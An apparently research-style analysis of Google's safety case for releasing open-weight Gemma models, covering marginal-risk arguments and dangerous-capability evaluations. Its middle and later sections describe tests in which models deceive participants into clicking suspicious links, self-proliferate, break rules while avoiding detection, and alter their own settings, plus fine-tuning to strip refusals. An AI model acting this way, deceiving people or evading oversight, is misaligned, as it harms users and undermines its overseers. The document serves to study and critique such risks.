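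The move does not show who would approve releasing a dangerous Gemma model. But independence matters more for the open-release clause than for most of the framework, because it is easier to exaggerate a release's benefits than to change a test result.

### Is the flexibility justified?

There are good reasons not to ban open releases at every CCL. Google argues that its security recommendations will have limited use unless the whole industry follows them. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding Gemma's weights prevents little harm and deprives people of a useful tool. The Decoder reported that Google, in its 2024 comments, credited open models with encouraging innovation and competition, widening access to AI in emerging markets and helping security research.

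A CCL is also an imperfect measure of danger. In version 2.0, Google said it had chosen the levels conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into actual harm. A model might reach a threshold in tests but be much less useful to a real attacker, who also needs materials, equipment and practice. A strict ban would mean treating the threshold as more precise than it is.

The balance could also differ between domains. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and Google expects automated defence to offset some of the danger from cyber attacks. Google is less hopeful about defences against CBRN threats, a difference that a single ban for all CCLs would not reflect.

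But the clause leaves too much open, because Google gives no method for weighing the benefits against the risks. It does not say which benefits count, whether its own commercial gain is one of them, or whether "the risks" means the model's total risk or only what it adds to the risk from other models. It also does not say how sure it must be of the answer, or commit to publishing its reasoning. Two careful people could therefore follow the clause and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

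The wording also doesn't account for the permanence of a release. If Google waits six months to publish a safe model, the world loses six months of benefits, but Google could never undo the release of a dangerous one. The clause requires only that the benefits exceed the risks, even if slightly, and this difference is a reason to require a larger margin when the evidence is uncertain.

Outside experts have written little about the clause. Williams and colleagues quote it in an appendix, but their criticism is about comparisons with competitors. The GovAI review of version 3.1 does not discuss it. The forum post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* is about version 1.0, which had no such clause.

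General work on open models offers some alternatives. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a GovAI paper, argues that open release has usually done more good than harm for software, but that the risks may outweigh the benefits for some highly capable AI models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of openness, with each decision based on demonstrated safety and the circumstances of the release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how this might work. More advanced models would face stricter conditions, and developers might give the weights of some future models only to verified users for approved purposes.

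Google could adopt part of this without giving up its flexibility. For a Gemma model at CBRN uplift level 1, it could commit in advance to testing versions whose refusals it had removed, naming the public models it used for comparison, and having outside experts check the result before it published the weights.

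## What reasons has Google given for judging Gemma releases safe?

Google has mainly argued that a new Gemma model adds very little danger, because people can already get larger models elsewhere. The Gemma Team made this argument for Gemma 1, 2 and 3 but left it out of its report on Gemma 4. Google has also claimed that Gemma's dangerous capabilities are low, that it can learn much of what it needs to know about Gemma from tests of stronger Gemini models, and that open models do a lot of good. These arguments were reasonable for the first models, which were weak, but they are harder to accept for Gemma 4, which is far more capable and for which Google has published less evidence.

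### The argument in each generation

Google gave its fullest explanation with the first models, in February 2024. In *Gemma* (2024), the Gemma Team acknowledged that it could not filter the model's replies or stop people from fine-tuning it for harmful purposes, although the terms of use prohibited such fine-tuning. The team still expected Gemma to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", given the capabilities of larger systems that were already available. It also thought Gemma would be useful for research, auditing and building products, so it concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

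The team acknowledged that the release was irreversible, that the harms of open models were "not yet well defined", and that nobody had an established method for evaluating such models. It said it might try longer testing, staggered releases or other ways of giving people access as capabilities advanced.

Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), a blog post from launch day, says that for any model Google releases, the benefits must be significant and the risks of misuse must be low or possible to mitigate. Google also wrote that it had held Gemma to a "higher bar" than its proprietary models when evaluating the risk of abuse, because fewer safeguards were available for open models.

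The later reports reach the same conclusion, but the reasoning changes:

| Generation | Added risk | Standard for release | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | Negligible, given larger accessible systems | Benefits outweigh risks | A "higher bar" than for proprietary models |
| Gemma 2 | Negligible, given larger and more powerful open models | "Net positive impact" | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with Gemini's results alongside |
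| Gemma 3 | Negligible, given larger powerful open models | Benefits "significantly outweigh" foreseeable risks | A shorter set of tests, plus one of CBRN knowledge |
| Gemma 4 | No estimate | Benefits "significantly outweigh" foreseeable risks | "The same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" |

*Gemma 2* (2024) compares the new models with other open models instead of with accessible systems in general. This comparison is fairer because the maker of a hosted model can still act against misuse.

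The standard for testing fell between 2024 and 2025. Google had wanted a higher standard for Gemma because open models have fewer safeguards, which is still true. For Gemma 3, the team justified running fewer tests by citing its tests of stronger models, but did not explain why open models no longer needed the higher standard. Even if Google gave Gemma 4 the same evaluations as Gemini, that is less than it promised in 2024.

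The standard for release also changed. Under the two conditions from 2024, Google could not release a model with serious risks that it was unable to mitigate, however useful the model was. If Google only has to weigh benefits against risks, a large enough benefit could justify a serious risk. But the word "significantly" requires a wider margin than the framework's open-release clause, which requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks. The word "foreseeable" weakens the promise again, since the team had written in 2024 that people were still discovering new misuses of open models.

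The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not claim that the release will have a negligible effect. It also omits a statement from the two previous reports that the team had not yet received any reports of malicious use. Neither omission shows that Google changed its mind or received such reports, as the team may have just shortened the text. But the report makes only a general promise about benefits and risks, and does not explain how Google weighed them for Gemma 4.

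In its April 2026 announcements, Google still did not explain why it judged Gemma 4 safe to release despite the risk of misuse. Its launch post said that the models go through the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary ones. These protocols presumably protect the models from tampering, which matters to companies that want to install them but has little to do with what a malicious user could do with them. In a second post, about the new licence, Google named autonomy, control and clarity as benefits for developers and did not discuss misuse. Google also did not stagger the release, although the Gemma Team had once suggested it might. The weights were on Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama on launch day.

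### What is marginal risk?

The Gemma Team was making a claim about marginal risk when it called the effect of a release "negligible". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. If a model gives someone a dangerous recipe that a search engine would find in a minute, the marginal risk is close to zero, even though the answer may look alarming.

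The marginal risk of a release depends on what it is compared with. The Gemma Team chose to compare Gemma with other open models, and by that comparison the marginal risk tends to fall whenever any company publishes a stronger model.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also used marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights, for which Google had submitted comments. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency considered the specific risks of open weights rather than the general risks of AI. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the weights of "currently available systems". This supports Google's decision to release the early Gemma models but has little bearing on Gemma 4, which came out almost two years later. A company can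 also reasonably set itself a stricter standard than the law does.

Kapoor and colleagues published their paper six days after the first Gemma release. They looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyber attacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk. This finding is mainly about missing evidence, though supporters of open models sometimes take it to mean that the risk is low. For some kinds of misuse, it probably was. If researchers could not measure the marginal risk of open models, Google could not have had strong evidence that Gemma's was negligible.

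The paper also sets out how to do a proper assessment. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps. The Gemma reports cover only some of them:

1. **Specify the threat.** The Gemma Team does this briefly. It mentions deepfakes, disinformation and illegal material for the first two generations, and CBRN risks for Gemma 2 and 3.
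2. **Analyse the risk that exists without open models.** The reports contain no such analysis.
3. **Analyse the existing defences.** The team describes its own safeguards, but not society's defences against, say, a flood of disinformation.
4. **Give evidence of the marginal risk.** The team states its belief that the effect will be negligible and points to larger models. It does not compare Gemma with any of them on a particular threat.
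5. **Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.** The reports do not do this.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** The team did this best in 2024, when it wrote that the harms were poorly understood.

Google may well have done more in private, though outsiders cannot check an assessment it has not published. It described a "systematic internal review" of the first Gemma models, and few developers would put a full risk assessment in a technical report, which is mostly about how a model works.

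### Are Gemma's dangerous capabilities low?

The tests for dangerous capabilities were the best-supported part of Google's case for Gemma 2. The team tested the largest model on hacking, finding flaws in code, copying itself to other computers and persuading people, and asked the Gemma models questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. It published most of the results and judged the models' CBRN knowledge to be low. Google had also said that its tests of the first Gemma models covered CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomous replication, but the table of safety results in the team's report has scores only for toxicity, bias and truthfulness.

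For Gemma 3, Google kept only the CBRN knowledge test, because the model had improved at science. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) reported a "low risk level".

By the same reasoning, Google had more cause to run a CBRN test on Gemma 4 than on Gemma 3. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 2 27B scored 34.3%, Gemma 3 27B 42.4% and Gemma 4 31B 84.3%. The 8-point rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, together with a larger one in mathematics, was enough to prompt a CBRN test of Gemma 3. The score rose another 42 points with Gemma 4, but Google has published no CBRN result for that model.

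Google can no longer rely on the low results for Gemma 2 and 3 as evidence about Gemma 4, which has much more knowledge or reasoning ability, although a high score on a science exam does not make a model useful for building weapons. Part of the improvement comes from letting Gemma 4 reason at length before it answers, but an attacker can use that reasoning mode too.

### Are stronger open models already public?

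More powerful open models were available when Gemma 2 and 4 were released, at least by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The site bases its ratings on votes from people who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The Gemma Team claimed that many open models were more powerful than Gemma 2, and its own table lists four open-weight models rated above Gemma 2 27B. But the team also wrote that Gemma 2 had set "a new state of the art" for open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

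The claim was weaker for Gemma 3. Farabet and Warkentin announced that in preliminary ratings it had beaten DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open model with 15 times as many parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* still cites the number of "larger powerful open models" to support the word "negligible". Google could not sensibly treat size as a sign of power in the risk assessment while advertising that its small model had beaten much larger ones.

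Google could have made the argument for Gemma 4 with better evidence. The team's leaderboard from June 2026 lists seven open-weight entries above Gemma 4 31B, all with at least 744 billion parameters. The highest, GLM 5.1, has a rating of 1475 against Gemma's 1451. On this scale, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model's answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) ≈ 53%.

The leading open model is therefore only slightly ahead of Gemma in ordinary conversation. The ratings do not measure how much either model would help someone making a nerve agent. Google would have to run the same dangerous-capability tests on both models to compare them on that.

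The larger models are also harder to run, so not every attacker could easily switch to them. According to Google's chart, Gemma 3 needs one high-end Nvidia chip, while some of its rivals need as many as 32. Google similarly advertises Gemma 4 as offering "frontier-level capabilities with significantly less hardware overhead".

Someone without the hardware could still use a large open model through a company that hosts it, so the difference is smaller than it might seem. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that these hosts know which models people are using, and that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. A strong model that runs at home is therefore more useful to someone who wants no record of their use.

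### Do Gemini's results carry over to Gemma?

Google has described in two ways how its tests of Gemini help it assess Gemma. Farabet and Warkentin wrote that testing more capable models "often informs" the assessment of less capable ones, which is hard to dispute. The Gemma Team uses a stronger rule of thumb, that such testing "often provides sufficient assurance", which allows Google to skip some tests on the weaker model.

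The logic is sound if its conditions hold. For example, if Gemini cannot guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and Gemma is worse than Gemini at every skill the task requires, then Gemma cannot do it either, and testing Gemma for this ability would waste experts' time.

This works only while Gemini passes the test. If Gemini can give dangerous help, Google learns nothing about whether a weaker model can too. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached various thresholds, so it already has this problem in some areas. For the next Gemma, it could rely on an older Gemini model that passed, if that model is still clearly stronger than the new Gemma. Otherwise, it would have to test the new Gemma directly.

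Gemini must also be stronger at the dangerous task, which a better average score does not guarantee. In Google's tests, Gemma 2 27B mostly scored below Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a few small exceptions. The exceptions were not alarming, but Google can find them only by testing both models.

Fine-tuning is a bigger problem. Google DeepMind made CellGemma by fine-tuning Gemma on cell data. Other people could fine-tune Gemma on data about a dangerous subject, and the result might be better in that narrow field than the Gemini model Google tested. Google's tests of Gemini would be more convincing evidence about Gemma if Google had also fine-tuned Gemini for the dangerous task and it had still failed.

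Google should assess what Gemini can do separately from whether Gemini is safe to release. Its approval of a Gemini model may depend partly on monitoring and account bans. A weaker Gemma model would have neither safeguard, so it could be more dangerous to release than the Gemini model.

### How much do the benefits count?

Google's evidence for the benefits consists mostly of download counts and examples. Developers have used Gemma for Navarasa, a project for Indian languages, and for BgGPT, a Bulgarian model. Google says Gemma supports automated state licensing in Ukraine, and that its work with Yale University on a Gemma-based model of cells revealed new pathways for cancer therapy. These examples show that people find Gemma useful, but not how much worse off they would be without it.

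Google is inconsistent in counting only the *added* risk of Gemma but all of its benefits. If attackers could easily use another open model, many of the developers in these examples could have done so too. NTIA analyzed marginal benefits as well as marginal risks, and Google should do the same.

The added benefit could still be much larger than the added risk. The Gemma Team wrote that Navarasa relied on Gemma's tokenizer, so another model might not have worked as well. A hospital or a government may also want a model with a clear licence from a company it knows, while a criminal probably does not care about either. To make this case, Google would have to explain what Gemma offers that other open models do not.

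The evidence is uneven across the three main benefits:

- **Privacy** is the clearest. A model that runs on a hospital's own computers does not send patient data to Google. Unfortunately, the same feature prevents Google from seeing misuse.
- **Research** benefits too, because scientists need weights for some work on how models function and how to make them safer. The Gemma Team released its original models before chat training as well as after, partly to encourage such research. But Kapoor and colleagues note that some questions, such as how a model picks up biases, also require the training data, which Google does not publish.
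- **Competition** is the least certain. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to reduce market concentration, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, lists the effect of open weights on competition as a key gap in the evidence. Small companies can build on Gemma for free, but a free model from Google could also make it harder for them to sell their own.

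### Can negligible risks add up?

Williams and colleagues' warning about small increases in risk applies to Google's own series of releases as well as to competition between companies. Google described the effect of each of three successive generations as negligible, each time comparing the new model with what was already available at the time. It did not publish an estimate of how much risk the three releases had added in total, or how much they and competing models had added since 2024.

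Other companies can also cite Gemma to justify their own releases, which Google can then cite to justify the next Gemma. This is hard to check because the Gemma Team does not name the larger models it has in mind or discuss whether releasing them was wise.

Part of this objection has a good answer. Google does not control what other companies publish, so it can learn what its own decision will change by comparing Gemma with the world as it is. But Google's decision also affects what others do later, which the usual comparison leaves out.

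The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that a company or regulator decide how much total risk it will tolerate, then compare the marginal risk with that fixed limit. Small increases would then count towards a total. The limit need not stop progress, since better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve. For example, a company might more safely release a model that finds software flaws once most software makers use similar tools to fix their own.

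The Gemma reports do not address the objection. In their post on Gemma 3, Farabet and Warkentin called on the industry to "collectively develop risk-proportionate approaches to safety", so they at least recognise that companies have to work on this together. But making precautions proportionate to each model's risk does not limit the total risk from all models.

Google's best answer would be the Frontier Safety Framework, because its threshold for CBRN uplift does not change when a competitor releases a stronger model. If Google tested every new Gemma model against that threshold and published the results, readers could see the models getting closer to it, even in small steps.

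## What have tests of Gemma's dangerous capabilities found?

Google's tests found that Gemma 2 was weak at hacking and could not set up copies of itself on other computers. It was good at getting people to like it but poor at convincing them of false claims. Google also judged that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3's knowledge of CBRN dangers was limited. These results date from 2024 and early 2025 and cover models much weaker than Gemma 4. For Gemma 4, Google's technical report and model card describe tests of how often the model gives harmful answers. These tests do not show how much the model could help an attacker who had removed its refusals.

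### How the 2024 tests worked

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists abilities that could make an AI model dangerous, including finding flaws in computer systems, deceiving people, changing their beliefs, building new AI systems and breaking out of the computer the model runs on. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed practical tests for several of these abilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), and the Gemma Team used their methods for *Gemma 2*.

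Google had already run similar tests on its first Gemini models. According to *Gemini* (2023), the strongest could solve entry-level hacking challenges, but all of them struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. Google also tested whether those models had situational awareness, meaning whether they could reason about the computer systems around them and modify those systems when they had a reason to. The Gemma Team reports no such test for Gemma 2.

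The hacking tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. It gets no partial credit. The Gemma Team used three sets of challenges: 76 from a public collection called InterCode-CTF, which are the easiest; 13 that Google wrote; and 13 based on Hack the Box, a training site for security professionals. The team left out the InterCode challenges that need internet access, so its scores cannot be compared with those that other developers have published.

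In a related test, the model answers multiple-choice questions about computer code, such as whether a function contains a security flaw.

Self-proliferation means that a model starts copies of itself on other machines and obtains the resources, such as computing power, to keep them running. The team tested Gemma 2 on ten challenges that such a model would need to master. The easiest was to install a Bitcoin wallet, and another was to set up an open-source language model on a cloud server. To pass a challenge, Gemma 2 had to complete all of it without help.

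Models rarely manage this, so the team also used two finer measures. It divided the ten challenges into 45 smaller steps, or milestones, and tested the model on each separately. It also measured, in bits, how much help an expert would have to give the model to get it through every challenge. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

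For persuasion, the team recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay participants, and had them talk to the model in four studies:

- **Charm Offensive:** The participant and the model play two friends who are catching up after a long time. Afterwards, the participant says whether they felt a personal connection, would speak to the chatbot again, and so on.
- **Hidden Agenda:** The participant thinks the chatbot is there to help them learn something. Its secret goal is to get them to click a suspicious link, look up a researcher's email address or run some unreadable code in their browser. The model succeeds if they do it.
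- **Money Talks:** The participant learns that they will receive a £20 bonus, and the model tries to talk them into giving as much of it as possible to charity.
- **Web of Lies:** The participant and the model discuss simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. The model argues for the right answer in half of the conversations and for the wrong one in the other half. The team measures how far the participant's belief moves.

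### What could Gemma 2 do?

The Gemma Team tested the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, and published the scores of older Gemini models for comparison.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: InterCode-CTF | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Hacking: Google's own challenges | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hacking: Hack the Box | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
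| Self-proliferation: whole challenges | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation: milestones | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Self-proliferation: expert help needed | 12,462 bits | 13,026 bits | 11,046 bits |
| Participants who felt a personal connection | 80% | 69% | 82% |
| Participants who clicked the suspicious link | 34% | 18% | 36% |
| Participants who found the email address | 9% | 18% | 12% |
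| Participants who ran the code | 11% | 14% | 17% |

Gemma 2 solved almost half of the easiest hacking challenges but only one of the 26 harder ones. It was also bad at finding flaws in code. Like earlier models, it did little better than guessing on three of the data sets. It did better on a fourth, SecretPatch, scoring 72%, close to Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 74%.

In the self-proliferation tests, Gemma 2 could not even install the Bitcoin wallet from start to finish, though it completed 49% of the separate milestones. These results are consistent, because one failed step is enough to fail a challenge. There are 4.5 milestones per challenge on average. If a model had a 49% chance of completing each one, and the chances were independent, its chance of completing a whole challenge would be

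0.49^4.5 ≈ 4%.

If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, the same calculation gives about 62%. This is only a rough guide because real steps vary in difficulty. Still, it suggests that a score of zero can rise quickly once a model becomes reliable at the individual steps. The Gemma 2 result is therefore poor evidence about later generations.

Gemma 2 was most capable at building rapport. The Gemma Team called it "an excellent conversationalist", and 75% of participants wanted to speak to it again, compared with 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A sample of 100 people can easily produce a gap of five percentage points by chance. But Gemma 2 was clearly close to a much stronger model at building rapport, which it was not in hacking.

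Participants found Gemma 2 likeable, but it was not unusually good at changing what they did or believed. Those who talked to it did not donate significantly more or less than people who had not talked to any chatbot. In Web of Lies, human persuaders moved participants' beliefs by an average of 23 percentage points towards the wrong answer, while Gemma 2 had no detectable effect. When Gemma 2 argued for the right answer, it moved beliefs by 18 points towards that answer, about as much as the humans did.

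The Hidden Agenda results look more worrying because a third of participants clicked the link. The team suggests that people were less careful than usual because they trusted a study on Prolific. The result shows that Gemma 2 could carry out a simple deception, but not how much it added to the danger, because there is no figure for how many people would have clicked if an ordinary web page had asked them to.

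These results fit Google's view in 2024 that Gemma 2 posed little danger from hacking or self-proliferation. *Gemini 2.5* reported in 2025 that InterCode-CTF and Google's own challenges had become too easy for Gemini, while those from Hack the Box were still too hard, so none of the three could measure much of the progress from one Gemini generation to the next. Google had retired them all by the time it tested Gemini 3 Pro.

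### What did the CBRN tests show?

The Gemma Team tested Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 in much the same way. It tested biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge with multiple-choice questions from an internal Google data set, and chemistry knowledge with questions about chemical hazards developed by Macknight and colleagues. It concluded both times that the models' knowledge in these areas was low.

The team tested Gemma 3 because its science results had improved. This makes sense, since a model that has improved at ordinary science questions may have improved at dangerous ones too. The chemistry that helps explain pesticides, for example, also helps explain nerve agents.

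In a multiple-choice test, the model picks each answer from a list, so scoring thousands of answers is cheap and requires no expert. But these tests measure only whether a model can recognise a correct fact. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs a usable plan, help when an experiment fails and warnings about mistakes they did not know they were making.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which assesses a later Gemini model, describes the information in such test questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" to help someone cause harm. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If Gemma 3 lacked basic facts about a pathogen, it could hardly guide someone through making it unless that person supplied the facts. A high score would have called for better tests but would not have shown that the model was dangerous.

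The Gemma Team did not publish either generation's scores, the number of questions, the score that would have counted as high, or Gemini's results on the same test. Gemma 3 could have scored much higher than Gemma 2 and still have counted as low without readers knowing. For hacking, by contrast, readers can see that Gemma 2 solved 34 of the easiest challenges and judge how worrying that is.

### What has Google reported about Gemma 4?

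The safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* covers only content-safety tests and gives no scores for CBRN knowledge, hacking or manipulation. The safety section of the model card, a shorter document that Google DeepMind publishes with the weights on Hugging Face, gives none either. Both sections describe automated and human tests and report "minimal policy violations", an improvement over earlier Gemma models, and few unjustified refusals.

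The low rate of unjustified refusals is useful to know because a model could avoid harmful answers by refusing nearly everything. Google also ran the tests without safety filters, which was the right choice for Gemma because users can leave the filters out.

But the models still had their safety training when Google tested them. A model can pass a content-safety test because it is unable to help with something dangerous, or because it is able to help but refuses. With a hosted chatbot, the user gets no help in either case. The difference matters for an open-weight model because users can train it further. If Gemma 4 were able to help with a chemical attack but reliably refused, it would do very well on content-safety tests and could still be dangerous after a few hours of further training.

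Google also gives no numbers for the Gemma 4 tests, so readers cannot tell what rate "minimal" refers to or whether the models do worse in some categories than in others. The team was more open about Gemma 2. When human raters compared the 27-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of safety prompts, they preferred Gemma's answer 49.6% of the time and GPT-4o's 39.6%, and the rest were ties.

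A general claim of improvement would also leave out part of the Gemma 2 results. The team reported a significantly lower rate of policy violations, but the average toxicity score on RealToxicity, a public benchmark, was slightly worse, at 8.84 for the largest Gemma 2 model compared with 8.04 for the older Gemma 1.1 7B. Both results can be true because the two tests measure different things. Readers can see the difference only because the team published the benchmark scores.

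The older capability tests cannot substitute for tests of Gemma 4. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a general test of command-line work, Gemma 4 31B scored 36%, compared with 4% for Gemma 3 27B. Many hacking and self-proliferation tasks need the same basic skills, so Gemma 4 would probably do much better at them than Gemma 2 did, but Google would have to run the tests to find out how much better.

### How does this compare with Gemini 3 Pro?

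Google published its report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, five months before the first Gemma 4 models came out. Google had run its full set of early warning evaluations on Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that the model had reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. The published evidence for Gemini is newer or more extensive than the evidence for Gemma in every domain.

| Domain | Gemini 3 Pro | Most recent result in the Gemma 2, 3 and 4 reports |
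|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Multiple-choice and open questions, attack scenarios, outside testing | Gemma 3: multiple-choice questions, without scores |
| Cyber attacks | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 full attacks | Gemma 2: 35 of 102 older challenges |
| Harmful manipulation | A study with 610 people, plus automated tests | Gemma 2: four persuasion studies |
| Machine learning research | Five research tasks | None |
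| Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, 1 of 4 stealth challenges | None, though Gemma 2's self-proliferation tests are related |

The difference is especially large for CBRN. Besides multiple-choice questions, Google DeepMind asked Gemini 3 Pro open-ended questions about a range of threats, and experts examined the answers for anything that would help an attacker. Other experts worked through attack scenarios one stage at a time. For each stage, they had a summary of what someone could learn from the internet alone, and they tried to get something more useful from the model.

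They found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time. Its answers were usually accurate but left out details that a group with few resources would need. Its nuclear answers were more actionable but added little to what was already on the web. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that it could save time for technically trained people, but that it was of little use to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. A multiple-choice test of Gemma could not reveal such a pattern, even if its scores were published.

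Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory work related to a biological threat. Some had help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had only the internet. Such trials are slow and expensive, so it would be unreasonable to expect one for every Gemma release. Expert questioning is more practical because it needs no laboratory and Google already has the scenarios.

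For cyber attacks, Google replaced the old challenges with a benchmark that tests skills real attackers need, such as gathering information about a target, writing tools and staying hidden. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold by solving 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google then tested it on 13 harder challenges that simulate a whole attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none, so Google concluded that it was still below the critical capability level.

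Gemma 2's scores cannot be converted into scores on these newer tests. A 2026 Gemma model might solve several of the 12 hard challenges or none. Either result would be useful, because Google has already worked out with experts how the skills in the benchmark relate to the cost of real attacks.

Google's manipulation study of Gemini 3 Pro also differs from the ones it ran on Gemma 2. Some participants discussed a topic with a chatbot that tried to change their minds and could use manipulative techniques, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured changes in their opinions and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was significantly more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma 2 did not significantly raise donations in 2024, but the studies are too different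 to show how much of the change comes from better models.

Google had less need to test Gemma's ability to do machine learning research because Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, had an overall score far below the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro was given five tasks that would each take a human engineer several hours, such as an experiment on how a model's performance changes with its size.

The misalignment tests measure whether a model could escape human control. In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by breaking the rules if it avoids getting caught. In one test of situational awareness, the model must notice that its settings limit the length of its replies and then change those settings. Gemini 3 Pro solved few of these challenges. The tests are also relevant to Gemma, because Google cannot ensure that people who download and run a model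 will supervise it.

If the "same" evaluations that Google says Gemma 4 went through include the ones in the table, Google already has Gemma 4 results for all five domains and could publish them, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Do the results cover specialist versions?

Google also publishes versions of Gemma trained further in a particular field, and results for the general model may not apply to them. The Gemma 2 report includes hacking scores for one such version, CodeGemma 7B, which is made for programming. It solved 12 of the 76 InterCode challenges and none of the harder ones.

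CodeGemma scored well below Gemma 2 27B on the hacking tests, but it was an older model with about a quarter as many parameters. The fairer comparison would be with the ordinary first-generation Gemma 7B, for which the team gives no hacking score. The results therefore don't show whether the extra training in programming made CodeGemma better at hacking.

The same question matters more for versions with biomedical training, such as MedGemma, CellGemma and TxGemma, which Google made for drug development. The CBRN results for Gemma 2 and 3 come from the general models, which may have lacked knowledge that the extra training added.

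Each version would also need a test that suits its purpose. Multiple-choice questions might work for MedGemma, which can answer questions in words, but they wouldn't test most of what is new about CellGemma, which predicts how cells react to drugs. A model that predicts whether a molecule is poisonous can help a chemist reject a bad drug candidate, but someone else could use it to search for poisons. To assess that risk, testers would have to compare the model's predictions with what a chemist could do using existing software.

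Many specialist versions of Gemma don't need elaborate testing, because training a model to describe X-rays or answer questions from expectant mothers is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Google could reserve the more expensive tests for versions trained on pathogens, toxic chemicals or similar subjects.

### Why is a score only a lower bound?

A capability test shows the minimum a model can do. If Gemma 2 solved 34 challenges in Google's test, it might solve more with better tools, more attempts or further training, and people who have the weights can try all three for as long as they like.

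The effect of more attempts can be large. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of solving a hacking challenge each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

Google allows for this when it tests Gemini. It gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Repetition helps most when success is easy to recognise. A hacker can immediately tell whether a password works, but a novice who receives 100 recipes for a toxin may not know which one is right.

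Tools can make a similar difference. According to its model card, the Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters scored 8.7% alone and 17.2% with a search engine on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. A low score on a closed test of CBRN knowledge might underestimate what Gemma could do with access to the internet or a folder of scientific papers.

Fine-tuning is the hardest of the three to account for. The safety sections of the Gemma 2, 3 and 4 reports describe no test of a model that Google had deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous. OpenAI ran such tests on its own open-weight models in 2025. Google could do this in two stages, first removing the refusals to measure the dangerous knowledge the model already has, then training the model on data about a dangerous subject to measure how much an attacker could add.

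The second kind of training requires good data and some skill, which many would-be attackers lack. But if even one person does it well and publishes the resulting weights, everyone else can download a dangerous version as easily as the original. Google would therefore learn little by testing only what a typical user could achieve.

The scores are a lower bound on Gemma's abilities, but not on the harm it could cause. Google DeepMind describes evaluations of CBRN risks as "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", partly because laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Google can measure how accurately written tests predict real harm only through experiments with human participants, such as the Panoplia trial.

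Outsiders can do some of the missing testing, because they do not need Google's permission to test a model they can download. Google has put its hacking challenges on GitHub, so a researcher could run them on Gemma 4, with or without fine-tuning it first, and compare the result with Gemma 2's score of 1 in 13. The CBRN test would be harder to repeat, because the biological, radiological and nuclear questions come from Google's internal data set.

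## How far behind Gemini is Gemma, and does the gap limit the risk?

When Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, the largest model was about a year behind Gemini, with general test scores close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025. This gap makes it unlikely that Gemma 4, as released, could give much help with building a weapon of mass destruction, because Google had tested stronger Gemini models for that and placed them below its alert threshold. The gap is less reassuring for cyber attacks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached that alert threshold. The gap also only delays the open release of each capability, and Google has not promised to maintain the gap.

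### The gap in April 2026

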